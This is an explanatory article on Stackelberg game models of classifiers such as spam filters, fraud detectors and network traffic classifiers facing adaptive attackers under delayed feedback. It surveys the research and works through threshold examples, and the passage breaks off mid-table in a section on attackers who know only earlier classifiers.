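# Stackelberg Games with Delayed Feedback: Adaptive Attackers against Deployed Classifiers

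## A classifier and an attacker as leader and follower

A Stackelberg game is a model of two players who move in a fixed order. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who also gave the usual example, a company that sets its output before its rival does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they work on, explains that going first gives the company an advantage.

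Researchers in machine learning use the same model for a different conflict. A mail provider, a bank or an online platform runs a classifier, which is a rule that assigns each input to a class: spam or ordinary mail, fraudulent payment or honest one, forbidden content or permitted. Somebody wants inputs of the forbidden kind to get through. That person tries something, learns sooner or later whether it worked, and changes the next attempt. The party that deploys and updates the classifier is the defender, and the party that changes its inputs to get past it is the attacker. (Papers also call the defender the learner, the decision-maker or the Jury, and the attacker the data generator, the agent or the Contestant.)

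In practice, much of the difficulty is that both sides keep adjusting while their feedback arrives late. The attacker learns only after a delay what worked, and the defender learns only after a delay which inputs were attacks. Models of this longer contest start from a simpler game that the two sides play once, with full information.

### The one-round game

The defender moves first and picks a classifier. The attacker looks at it and picks an input. The classifier flags the input or lets it pass, each side receives its payoff, and the game ends.

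The classifier can harm the defender by missing an attack or by flagging a legitimate input, which is a false alarm. False alarms make the problem hard, because if they did no harm, the defender could flag everything.

The attacker's best response to a classifier is the input that gives the attacker the highest payoff against it. A defender that knows what the attacker wants can work out this response in advance for every classifier it might deploy, then choose the classifier that gives the defender the highest payoff once the attacker has responded. That choice and the attacker's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. The calculation starts with the follower's problem, even though the follower moves second.

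A deployed classifier is roughly a commitment, meaning an action that the leader can't quietly take back once the follower has seen it. A spam filter, for example, applies one rule to everything that arrives, and the defender needs data, testing and a release to replace it. The filter also reacts to anyone who sends it something, so a spammer can open an account with the provider and send test messages to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that if a spam filter stays in place for many months, it is rational for spammers to write the emails most likely to pass that particular filter.

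Research on physical security usually uses Stackelberg equilibrium for the same reason. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the example of a game ranger who predicts where the elephants will be and commits to a patrol plan, while the poachers know both the plan and where the elephants actually are.

### A filter with a single threshold

A small numerical example shows what the equilibrium changes. Suppose every input has a score x between 0 and 1, which also measures the attacker's gain if the input gets through. The score could represent how aggressive a sales email is, or how large a fraudulent payment is. The filter flags every input with x at or above a threshold θ, and the attacker gains nothing from a flagged input.

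An attack at θ or above earns the attacker 0, and below θ a higher score earns more, so the attacker's best response is to play just below θ, for a gain of almost exactly θ. The defender loses the same amount to the attack, plus (1 − θ)² from false alarms. The false-alarm term takes this form if legitimate inputs are concentrated at low scores, so that a high threshold flags few of them.

The defender's loss after the attacker responds is therefore θ + (1 − θ)². Its slope, 1 − 2(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.5, which is the best commitment. The defender's loss there is 0.75, with 0.5 from the attack and 0.25 from false alarms.

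A defender that ignores the attacker's response tunes the filter to past data. All the recorded attacks were at x = 0.8, so the obvious threshold is θ = 0.8, which catches them all with the fewest false alarms.

| Threshold θ | Loss while attacks stay at 0.8 | Loss once the attacker has adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

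At deployment this defender has a loss of 0.04. The attacker then moves to just below 0.8, and the loss rises to 0.84. A test on past data would have favoured the wrong threshold, because against the old attacks the loss at θ = 0.5 is about six times the loss at θ = 0.8.

Retuning doesn't help the defender either if it keeps tuning to the last attack it saw. The defender lowers the threshold a little, the attacker lowers x a little, and this continues until x is about 0.38. At that point the false alarms from catching the attack would do more harm than the attack itself, so the defender stops trying to catch it and sets θ = 1. The attacker then returns to the top of the scale, and the cycle repeats.

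### Where the model comes from

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) began the study of classification as a game between these two parties in *Adversarial Classification*. They objected that standard methods treat the data as independent of the classifier, even though spammers write their messages with the filter in mind. They argued that methods that allow for drifting data don't help much, because those methods don't let the drift depend on the classifier.

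In their game, the adversary gains 20 for every spam that passes as legitimate. In the simplest version it can only add words to a message, and it loses 1 for each, so it will add up to 20. The classifier loses 1 for a missed spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false alarm. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With a penalty of 10 for false alarms, naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam, missed 94 of the spams. Once the adversary added its words, the same filter missed all 481. A version that took the adversary's plan into account missed 93 and raised no false alarms.

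That recovery makes the defense look a little better than it is. The adversary in this experiment plans against a filter it believes is naive, and the improved filter then responds to that plan with full knowledge of the adversary's cost function. The defender therefore moves last, although it would move first in a Stackelberg game. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. When spammers could add words, the two sides never settled down, much as in the threshold example, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Words that looked innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, so the spammers dropped them, and the words looked innocent again.

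In Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the defender is a learner that moves first by committing to a filter's parameters. The data generator then alters the messages, balancing a lower spam score against a penalty for changing each message. If several alterations are equally good for the data generator, the learner assumes the one that is worst for the learner. This nests one optimisation problem inside another, which is hard to solve in general even when everything in it is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found conditions under which the inner problem reduces to an equation that ordinary solvers can handle. Work on solving a version of this game with less computation continues in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

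"Stackelberg Games with Delayed Feedback" rejects two alternatives to the leader-follower model. A worst-case model, in which the attacker wants whatever is worst for the defender, is too pessimistic because a fraudster wants profit and has no direct interest in the provider's error rate. A simultaneous-move model assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the filter before acting, which is false if the attacker can probe it.

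The tests used four collections of email, with each filter trained on samples from the oldest messages and run on later ones in order of date. Across all statistical comparisons, the best Stackelberg filter significantly beat a standard support vector machine (a common classifier) 69 times and lost 6 times. Against a filter built on the simultaneous-move model, it won 16 times and lost 14. On the one collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well. These results support planning for an attacker's response, but they are much weaker evidence about the order of moves, because the spammers in the recorded mail had responded to whatever filters were then in use and never saw the ones under test.

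The third starting point is *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). A Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts or rejects. A Contestant with features x may then change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes the features only if the cost is below 2. The Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which the classifier's decision on the altered features matches the true label of the original ones.

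Hardt and colleagues showed that the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier if the cost function is "separable", which roughly means that each state has a number and the cost of a move is the increase in that number, or zero if the number falls. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes the same obstacle. Hardt and colleagues also addressed the objection that a defender could keep its classifier secret. They wrote that details leak and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions.

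### If both sides move at once

The natural alternative to the Stackelberg model is a game in which defender and attacker choose simultaneously. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) analyses such a game with a penalty for false alarms. It finds that in most cases of interest no equilibrium exists in which both sides play one fixed action, because the attacker can evade a fixed classifier and the defender can detect a fixed attack. The defender therefore has to randomise. The paper also proves that the defender loses nothing by randomising only among thresholds on the attacker's reward, which greatly reduces the number of classifiers to consider.

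Their model doesn't quite fit the filter above, because their attacker keeps its reward even when the defender detects it, as when a malicious app earns money for its maker before the app store removes it. They acknowledge that spam is different. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) allows any payoff for detected and undetected attacks, so its model covers the filter.

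For the filter, the defender draws θ between about 0.30 and 1 from a distribution chosen so that an attack at x gets through with probability 0.30/x. Every x in that range then gives the attacker an average payoff of 0.30, so it has no reason to prefer one. About three times in ten, the draw is θ = 1 and the filter flags practically nothing. The defender's expected loss is about 0.49, compared with 0.75 for the best fixed threshold.

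The defender need not avoid moving first if it can randomise. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender's equilibrium strategy in their game is also the one that does best against the worst response, and that a Stackelberg leader who may randomise would choose a strategy with the same property. The defender could publish the probability of choosing each threshold and still lose only 0.49, as long as it hides the result of each draw. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) similarly lets the Jury in Hardt and colleagues' game publish a probability of acceptance for each input.

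However, this protection is easily lost in deployment. If the defender draws one threshold and keeps it for months, the attacker has time to learn it, and the loss is again θ + (1 − θ)², which is never below 0.75. Drawing a new threshold for every message avoids this, but the defender then has to treat identical messages differently, which may be hard to explain to the people who sent them.

### Attackers and strategic users

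Dalvi and colleagues wrote about spammers, while Hardt and colleagues wrote mostly about strategic users, whose interests partly agree with the defender's. In their opening example, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Zrnic and colleagues mention loan applicants who open many credit cards to raise their credit score. The bank, for its part, wants to lend to applicants who will repay. Similarly, both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college, so Hardt and colleagues thought that zero-sum models, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, suited their problem badly.

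When users are strategic, the defender can sometimes undo the damage completely. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, people who score 50 or more are qualified, and the Jury publishes a cutoff of 52. Every verdict is correct because the qualified make the effort to reach the cutoff, while the others find that it takes too much effort.

Nothing like this happens with the filter, because there is no deserving spammer whom the provider would like to let in. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, and the game would be zero-sum if not for false alarms, which the attacker's choice doesn't affect. Even so, the attacker is trying to benefit itself rather than cause as much trouble as possible. *Grinding the Space* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction. Applicants want to get in, not to sabotage the admissions system, while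 a fully adversarial agent would choose whatever change to its features maximises the defender's loss. The paper classes spammers as strategic rather than fully adversarial, and assumes that a spammer gets no value from an email altered so far that it is no longer spam.

Much of the theory was proved for strategic users, but the order of moves, the best response and the equilibrium carry over to attackers, since they require only that the follower maximise its gain minus its costs. The filter can also be described in Hardt and colleagues' terms. The attacker starts from x = 1, getting through is worth 1, and toning the attack down to x costs 1 − x, which leaves a net gain of x. That cost is separable, so it belongs to the class with efficient algorithms. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs meant to reflect what a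 spammer loses by, say, removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. The gaming was simulated from a cost model, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in that model but doesn't show that it works against live spammers.

The defender's payoff needs more care, because a guarantee about accuracy does not necessarily carry over to harm. Hardt and colleagues' Jury counts mistakes, and a heavily toned-down attack that gets through counts as much as a full-strength one. In the filter, the defender loses only as much as the attack still achieves, which is the only reason θ = 0.5 is worth using. If the defender lost 1 for every successful attack, regardless of strength, no threshold would beat switching the filter off, because the attacker would always tone the attack down just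 enough to pass.

Whether the effort followers spend on gaming the classifier is undesirable also depends on who they are. For loan applicants, it is a burden on people who may have done nothing wrong, and part of the literature tries to keep it low. A defender facing fraudsters would welcome an increase.

### What the one-round game takes for granted

In the one-round game the attacker responds at once. Zrnic and colleagues observe that most work on strategic classification implicitly assumes the same, so that the data reflect the attacker's best response as soon as the defender updates the model. Under this assumption, the loss of 0.04 in the threshold example would never be observed, but real defenders see it until the attacker notices that its attempts at 0.8 are failing and finds something better. If the defender updates faster than the attacker adapts, it may be unclear which of them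 is the leader.

The attacker also knows the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough by reverse engineering. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, described it as usually a pessimistic approximation, since neither mail providers nor card companies publish full accounts of their defences. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) warns that planning for a fully informed follower can still mislead a defender that hides its classifier. These models assume that the defender is equally well informed. Brückner and Scheffer's learner knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out, whereas *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) assumes leaders who know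 little or nothing about what the follower wants.

Finally, the game ends after one round. This may be close enough for a loan applicant who applies once, but a spammer comes back the next day and may accept a poor result today to influence the next filter. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a one-round model can account for some of this if the payoffs include what an attacker stands to lose later by being caught now. They also concede that some behaviour appears only in a model that includes repetition explicitly, such as cooperation that players sustain by threatening to punish each other in later rounds.

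## Which outcomes arrive late, and who has to wait for them

In the one-round game, the attacker responds at once and nobody waits. Suppose instead that a fraudster buys a phone with a stolen card on day 0, and the bank's classifier lets the payment through. The fraudster learns this on day 2, when the shop sends the phone. The bank first learns that it missed an attack on day 30, when the cardholder disputes the payment. It holds the case for a week, then retrains and deploys a new classifier on day 37. The fraudster keeps tailoring payments to the old classifier until day 40, when enough have been declined to reveal what changed.

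The dates are fictional, but they show the difference between four delays that are easy to confuse. The outcome delay, two days here, is how long the attacker waits to learn whether an attempt succeeded. The label delay, thirty days here, is how long the defender waits to learn which inputs were attacks. The response delay, D, is the number of rounds the defender waits before using what it has observed, so D = 7 if a round is a day. Classifier lag, three days for the fraudster, is the attacker's reliance on earlier classifiers because it doesn't know the current one.

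| Delay | Who waits | What sets its length | Whom it usually helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome delay | Attacker | The course of the attack, or a defender that withholds the result | Defender |
| Classifier lag | Attacker | How often the classifier changes and how fast the attacker can work out the new one | Defender |
| Label delay | Defender | The time that victims or investigators need | Attacker |
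| Response delay | Defender | The defender's own decision | Attacker, unless the defender has a reason to distrust its data |

Outcome delay and classifier lag often go together, because an attacker that learns from outcomes can't learn faster than they arrive. But either can be long while the other is short. A spammer with a test account sees within seconds whether a message got through, yet may need hundreds of messages to work out the filter's rule. A spammer with a leaked copy of the filter has no classifier lag, even if the results of its real campaign take weeks to arrive.

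The defender's two delays differ in who decides. A bank that retrains the moment a label arrives has D = 0 and is still a month behind the fraud. It would pay to shorten that month, and a fraudster can lengthen it by picking victims who rarely read their statements. Response delay starts only once the label is in, and the bank could end it whenever it liked. (A long D can protect against attackers who feed the classifier misleading data, which is the subject of a later section.)

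A defender usually faces many attackers, who adapt at different times. In *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a leader with many followers, each of whom reacts to the leader's policy after its own delay. Each follower's delay is private, and the leader knows only the distribution of delays. They prove that a plan made for infinitely many followers is nearly optimal for a large finite number. Their model contains no classifier, but it suggests that a mail provider may not need to know when any one spammer will adapt to a new filter, provided it knows roughly what share of them have done so.

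### Late, wrong, missing and bundled

A late outcome is still correct when it arrives, whereas a noisy one may be wrong. An attacker can reduce the effect of noise by making more attempts, but this doesn't shorten a delay. For example, if a test account sometimes misreports whether a message arrived, a spammer can send twenty copies and average the results, but if the results take a week, the spammer still has to wait a week.

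Some outcomes never arrive. A spammer who gets no reply can't tell whether the filter stopped the message, the recipient ignored it, or a reply is still coming. The defender has the same problem with labels, because it may never receive a report of a missed attack. If it waits a month and then labels everything unreported as honest, it mislabels the attacks that are reported later.

Batching means that outcomes arrive in groups. If a platform closes accounts every ten days, an attacker waits ten days for the result of an attempt made just after one round of closures, but hardly waits for the result of one made just before the next. Batching can also hide which attempt produced which result. An attacker that has tried five tricks since the last closures and then loses all its accounts on the same day doesn't know which trick gave it away. This loss of information is separate from the delay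 and would remain even if the platform closed accounts every hour.

### Partners who gain from late news

Most of the theory of late information comes from economics and concerns players who want to cooperate. It uses repeated games, in which the same players meet in every period and can punish bad behaviour later. Delay can help these players cooperate if the information is also unreliable, even though late information ought to weaken the threat of punishment.

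*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that people often lump together: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before accumulated information is released. The three are equivalent if the partners observe each other perfectly, but not if each sees only an imperfect signal of what the other did. The paper models a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The players learn nothing for n periods and then receive all n signals at once. For each n there is an equilibrium in which a bad enough batch of signals triggers punishment. The players' payoff in this equilibrium rises with n and approaches the payoff from full cooperation as n grows without limit.

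The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the model from *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019), where a firm sells one item per period, each time to a new customer. The firm earns 1 from a sale made with high effort and 1 + G from a sale made with low effort. Nobody else sees which effort it chose. The item turns out bad with probability p after high effort and with a larger probability q after low effort. Customers can punish the firm by refusing to buy for a while.

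Suppose first that quality becomes public at once and that a bad item costs the firm P in lost future sales. Cutting corners raises the chance of a bad item from p to q, so P is just large enough to offset the gain G from cutting corners when (q − p)P = G. An honest firm still produces some bad items, so this deterrent costs it an average of pP = G/(q/p − 1) per period.

If customers instead see results only in blocks of n items, and punish only when all n are bad, an honest firm is punished with probability pⁿ. Cutting corners once raises that probability to qpⁿ⁻¹, so the punishment must satisfy (q − p)pⁿ⁻¹P = G. The honest firm's expected loss, pⁿP, is again G/(q/p − 1), but the firm now bears it once per block, so its expected loss per period, ignoring discounting, falls to 1/n of what it was. Cutting corners several times within a block raises the risk more than proportionally, so the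 same punishment deters that too.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.4 and G = 0.9, the loss is 0.3, which leaves an honest firm with 0.7 per period if news is immediate. Blocks of two raise this to 0.85, and blocks of ten to 0.97. But the punishment must be worth 30 periods of full profit for blocks of two, and three billion periods for blocks of ten, because an all-bad block hardly ever happens. Results of this kind assume that players are "patient enough", and under this simple rule the required patience soon becomes unrealistic.

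Obara and Bhaskar don't need blocks. In their model each result becomes public after its own lag, which may be random, and the firm's best equilibrium payoff is

1 − [1/(1 + E)] · G/(q/p − 1),

where E is the expected wait, suitably discounted, until any result at all becomes public. The formula is exact if the lag has an upper limit, the firm is patient enough, the formula gives a positive number, and the players don't randomise their actions. For a very patient firm, a lag of exactly one period gives E = 1 and a payoff of 0.85 in the example. If half the results come out at once and half after two periods, the average lag is still one period, but the payoff is about 0.83. A prompt result about a later sale can overtake a slow result about an earlier one, so uneven lags shorten the wait for the first piece of news. A steady delay is therefore worth more than an erratic one of the same average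 length.

The proof is harder than the arithmetic above suggests, because the usual method for repeated games fails here. That method treats every period as a fresh start from what everybody knows, but a firm that has secretly cut corners knows that bad news is probably coming, and its customers don't. Obara and Bhaskar first prove that no equilibrium payoff can exceed the value the formula gives, then construct an equilibrium that attains it.

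### Lags that players can wait out

In the block model, all players receive the same information at the same time. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) studies players who each wait for their own signals and don't know what the others have already seen. The paper extends the folk theorems to games with such delays. These theorems state roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

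In the simplest case, every signal arrives within K periods, and the players can split the game into K + 1 separate threads. If K is six days, there are seven threads, and what a player does on a Monday depends only on what happened on earlier Mondays. All the news about last Monday has arrived by this Monday, so each thread is an ordinary game without lags. Patient players can still sustain any payoff they could with immediate signals, however noisy the signals are. They need more patience, though, because each thread's next move is a week away. A player who values tomorrow at 0.99 of today values next Monday at about 0.93.

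Threads are not fully reliable if a signal can take arbitrarily long or get lost, because no spacing is certain to be wide enough. Fudenberg and colleagues treat a lost signal as one with an infinite lag. For two players, they space the threads widely enough that signals are rarely late, and have the players treat late signals as lost. They also design the strategies so that, at regular intervals, each player is willing to continue in the same way whatever the other has seen, so a very late signal changes nothing. The proof requires signals to be almost always correct when they arrive and to have only a small chance of never arriving.

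With noisier signals or more than two players, the proof relies on the players exchanging messages, which it assumes they can do without delay. It also assumes that everyone who receives a signal about a given period receives the same one, though at different times. If the players' reports disagree, cooperation ends. A player who has seen no signal must therefore believe that another player probably has, or they could lie with little risk. The signals must also help to tell one player's cheating from another's. Even then, the theorem covers fewer outcomes, only those that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the one-round game.

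All of these results assume that each signal has a timestamp, so the player knows which period it refers to. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that if behaviour changes over time, it is unclear how players would interpret signals without timestamps. An attacker that loses five accounts on one day faces roughly this problem.

Pearce and colleagues, and Obara and Bhaskar, show that delay can raise players' payoffs, at least when both sides receive the same delayed information. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, under their conditions, delay does no harm in the limit as players become very patient. Neither result implies that a mail provider should delay the feedback a spammer receives.

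### From partners to opponents

Late news helps partners because it lets them protect their cooperation with less wasteful punishment. A spammer and a mail provider have almost nothing to cooperate on. Also, in the block model nobody has the news until its release, whereas a mail provider knows at once what its filter did with a flagged message. Only the sender waits, so the delay is closer to secrecy.

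One part of the argument still applies. Suppose a platform's check flags an honest account in 10% of periods and an attacker's in 40%, the same p and q as before. If the platform closes accounts after a single flag, it closes 10% of the honest accounts and 40% of the attackers' in the first period. If it waits two periods and closes only accounts flagged in both, it closes 1% and 16%, assuming the flags are independent. The odds that a closed account belongs to an attacker are then four times as high as under the one-flag rule. But more attackers survive, so closure has to hurt them more to deter them, and it can't hurt much if a new account is free.

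Zero-sum games match the conflict more closely, and delay doesn't necessarily make them insoluble. Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015) describe a result by Shmaya on two-player zero-sum games in which each side observes the other's moves perfectly but after arbitrary finite delays. Such games are determined in mixed strategies, which means that each game has a value that both sides can secure, or come as close to as they like, by randomising.

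The filter game is close to this class, since only the false alarms keep it from being zero-sum. But Shmaya's theorem assumes that players eventually see the actual moves, so it doesn't cover an attacker that learns only whether its messages passed and never sees the threshold. Knowing that a value exists also doesn't let the defender work out whether a longer delay would raise or lower it.

### The price of hiding an outcome

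A defender can keep an attacker waiting in two ways, which have very different drawbacks. It can block the attack silently, as when a mail provider accepts a message but never delivers it. Or it can let the attack run and act later, as an online game's operator would if it recorded cheaters for a month and then banned them all at once.

As a rough illustration, suppose the defender in the threshold filter example has moved to θ = 0.5 while the attacker is still sending at 0.8. If the defender blocks silently, it loses 0.25 per round, all from false alarms, until the attacker learns that it is failing and adapts. The loss then rises to 0.75 per round, so each round of delay reduces the defender's total loss by 0.5.

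If the defender instead lets the attacks run, the filter does nothing in the meantime and the loss is 0.80 per round, the same as with θ = 1. An attacker that adapted fully and at once would cause a loss of only 0.75 per round. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the later action recovers at least 0.05 for each round of delay, and more if the attacker would have taken time to adapt. Stopping the attacks later does not recover this loss by itself, but the defender might recover it by confiscating what the attacker gained or by exposing a whole network of accounts that would have scattered when the first one was closed.

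Late punishment also deters attackers less. An attacker's discount factor γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next round relative to this one. With γ = 0.9, a ban that arrives ten rounds later weighs about 35% as much in the attacker's decision as an immediate one. If the attacker keeps everything it earned before the ban, as in Dritsoula and colleagues' example of the malicious app, it may find the attack worthwhile even though a ban will follow.

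Silent blocking avoids most of this but moves the burden onto legitimate users. The false-alarm loss of 0.25 reflects how many of their messages the filter stops, but not what they can do about it. A user who gets an error message can rephrase, telephone or complain, while one who hears nothing may assume that the other person is ignoring them. If silence makes each false alarm three times as harmful, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the defender gains nothing from the attacker's ignorance. Users whom a platform has secretly marked for a later ban can't contest the decision either, because they don't know about it.

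When the defender lengthens the attacker's outcome delay, it also lengthens its own label delay for the messages it wrongly blocked. It discovers some of these mistakes through complaints, and people can't complain until they notice that their messages were blocked.

### Learning from labels that come late

Label delay is rarely deliberate, so the practical question is how well a defender can learn despite it. Li, Liang and Tizghadam study this question in *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay* for network operators, who prioritize urgent traffic, such as video calls, over traffic that can wait, such as email. The operator's classifier uses features such as packet lengths and the gaps between packets to assign each flow a priority. Somebody who wants better service can alter these features so that an ordinary download looks urgent.

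The operator can find out what a flow really was, but only after a delay, by inspecting the contents of its packets (deep packet inspection) or consulting a larger classifier on a remote server. Li and colleagues report that inspection systems for encrypted traffic can't keep up in real time. BlindBox needs minutes for every new connection, and Embark sends the inspection to a cloud provider, which adds communication time. This label delay comes from computation and distance, and the operator would prefer to avoid it.

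In each round of the model, the defender commits to a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score. One input then arrives. If it comes from an attacker, the attacker has already shifted its features to improve its scores, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the shift. The attacker chooses the best shift against the newest classifier it knows, which may be several rounds old. The true label arrives τ rounds after the input, and the defender uses it immediately, so D = 0.

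The basic algorithm, ROLC-NC, is for attackers with some classifier lag. When a label arrives, the algorithm looks up the classifier it was using τ rounds earlier, calculates which change in the weights would have reduced the loss from that old decision, and takes a small step in that direction from its current weights. It doesn't need information about which inputs came from attackers, what the attackers wanted or how long their lag was.

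ROLC-C is for attackers that know the current classifier, and it requires much more information. The late label must also include whether the input was an attack, and the defender must know the attacker's cost function. The algorithm calculates how far the attacker shifted the features in response to that round's classifier, and undoes the shift. It uses the original features to work out how the attacker would have responded to slightly different weights, and adjusts the classifier's weights accordingly. The other two algorithms, with a D added to their names, do the same when the label delay varies from round to round and the defender doesn't know it in advance.

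Li and colleagues prove a limit on each algorithm's regret, meaning its total extra loss over N rounds compared with the best fixed classifier chosen in hindsight.

| Algorithm | Attacker knows current classifier | Label delay | Upper limit on regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROLC-NC | No | Always τ | 2QZ√((1 + 4τ)N) |
| ROLC-C | Yes | Always τ | 2Z√((M + 4τB)N) |
| ROLC-NC-D | No | Varies | 2QZ√(Nτₘₐₓ + 4S) + a constant |
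| ROLC-C-D | Yes | Varies | 2√2·Z√(Nτₘₐₓ·M + 4BS) + a constant |

Z limits the size of the classifier's weights, and Q limits how sharply the cost can change with them. In the bounds for informed attackers, M is the average of Q² over honest and manipulated inputs, weighted by how common each is, and B is the larger of the two values. S is the sum of the label delays, and τₘₐₓ is the longest delay. When delays vary, the bounds also require that all but a limited number of labels arrive before the end.

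When the delays stay bounded, every bound grows more slowly than N, so the average shortfall per round still shrinks towards zero, though delay slows this down. For ROLC-NC, a label delay of 10 rounds multiplies the bound by √41, or about 6.4, compared with immediate labels, so the defender needs 41 times as many rounds to bring the average shortfall down to the same level. If the delay instead varies evenly between 0 and 20 rounds, the average is still 10 but the multiplier is about 7.7, because the bound depends on the longest delay as well as the total. Labels released together every 21 rounds have the same average and maximum delay, so they have the same bound.

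The guarantees in the table differ more than they appear to. For ROLC-NC, the best fixed classifier is evaluated on inputs that the attackers had tailored to the defender's changing classifiers. If the defender had used that fixed classifier all along, the attackers would have tailored their inputs to it instead, so ROLC-NC can have low regret and still do much worse than a good Stackelberg commitment. The proof for ROLC-C includes the attacker's response to the fixed classifier, so it bounds Stackelberg regret, the defender's total shortfall once that response is counted. This guarantee is more useful to a defender but requires a stronger assumption. All four proofs require the cost to be convex in the classifier's weights, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that small downhill steps lead to the bottom. For ROLC-C, the cost must be convex after the attacker has responded. The response introduces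 products of the weights, which may make a convex cost non-convex.

Li and colleagues ran their tests on 377,526 recorded flows, each with 100 features, which they sorted into four levels of urgency. Each run drew 100,000 flows at random and used the model's formula to manipulate about half of them. With a label delay of 10 rounds and a classifier lag of 10, ROLC-NC settled at an accuracy of 0.91. At those settings, attacks aimed at a classifier first arrive 10 rounds after its deployment, and the defender deploys a classifier trained on them 11 rounds later. Against attackers with no lag, ROLC-C reached 0.93. When the label delay varied between 0 and 20 rounds, ROLC-NC-D fell to 0.88, while ROLC-C-D stayed at 0.93.

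With the loss function that worked best, the accuracy of both fixed-delay algorithms was stable up to a label delay of 100 rounds, averaging 0.92 for ROLC-C and 0.90 for ROLC-NC. A fixed classifier fitted with full knowledge of the unmanipulated data, and tested without attacks, scored only 0.01 higher than ROLC-C. Beyond 100 rounds both algorithms became less accurate, and from 200 rounds ROLC-NC was slightly ahead. Knowing the attacker's costs, as ROLC-C does, apparently stops being an advantage when the labels are old enough, although the difference was small.

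The tests used real traffic but simulated attackers that followed the cost formula ROLC-C assumes, so the tests couldn't show what happens if the defender has the attacker's costs wrong. The delays may also have been too short. Li and colleagues report that their algorithms need less than 10 milliseconds of computation per round. If flows arrived at that pace, a label that took one minute would be at least 6,000 rounds late, and the longest delay they tested was 500. An operator with slower traffic, or one that labels only a sample of its flows, might stay within the tested range, but a busy operator that waits minutes for an inspection would be well outside it.

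## Attackers who know only earlier classifiers

Li and colleagues designed ROLC-NC to cope with attackers whose knowledge is out of date. A defender that knows how attackers guess at the current classifier can also exploit their mistakes, because it can predict what they will target. It is less clear whether hiding a classifier helps the defender in general, and some theoretical results imply that it can make the defender much worse off.

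The simplest case is a myopic attacker, which maximises its gain in the present round only. (An attacker that gives up gain now to influence later classifiers needs a different analysis.) This attacker knows every classifier the defender has used up to the previous round, but not the current one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that it estimates the current classifier by a weighted average of the old ones:

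estimate for round t = (hₜ₋₁ + w·hₜ₋₂ + w²·hₜ₋₃ + … + wᵗ⁻²·h₁) / (1 + w + w² + … + wᵗ⁻²)

Each h equals 1 if that round's classifier would let the input through and 0 if it would flag it. The estimate for any input is therefore between 0 and 1, and the attacker can treat it as the chance of getting through. The memory weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much older classifiers count in the estimate. With w = 0.5 and three past classifiers, the newest gets a weight of 4/7, the one before it 2/7 and the oldest 1/7.

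As w approaches 0, only the last classifier counts. Shao and colleagues compare this to students who assume that this year's admission rule will closely resemble last year's. As w approaches 1, all past classifiers count equally, which resembles "fictitious play", a standard model in which each player responds to the average of the other's past behaviour. The formula assumes that the attacker knows the past classifiers, whereas a real spammer would have to reconstruct the old filters from its own results.

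### Alternating thresholds

In the threshold example, an attacker with w close to 0 plays just below last round's threshold. If the defender never changes the threshold, the lag makes no difference, and the best fixed threshold is still θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.75 per round.

Suppose the defender instead alternates between θ = 1 and θ = 0.5, and used 0.5 just before round 1.

| Round | θ | Attack by an attacker that copies last round | Defender's loss | Attack by an attacker that has spotted the cycle | Defender's loss |
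| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Just below 0.5, gets through | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 | Just below 1, gets through | 1.00 + 0 = 1.00 |
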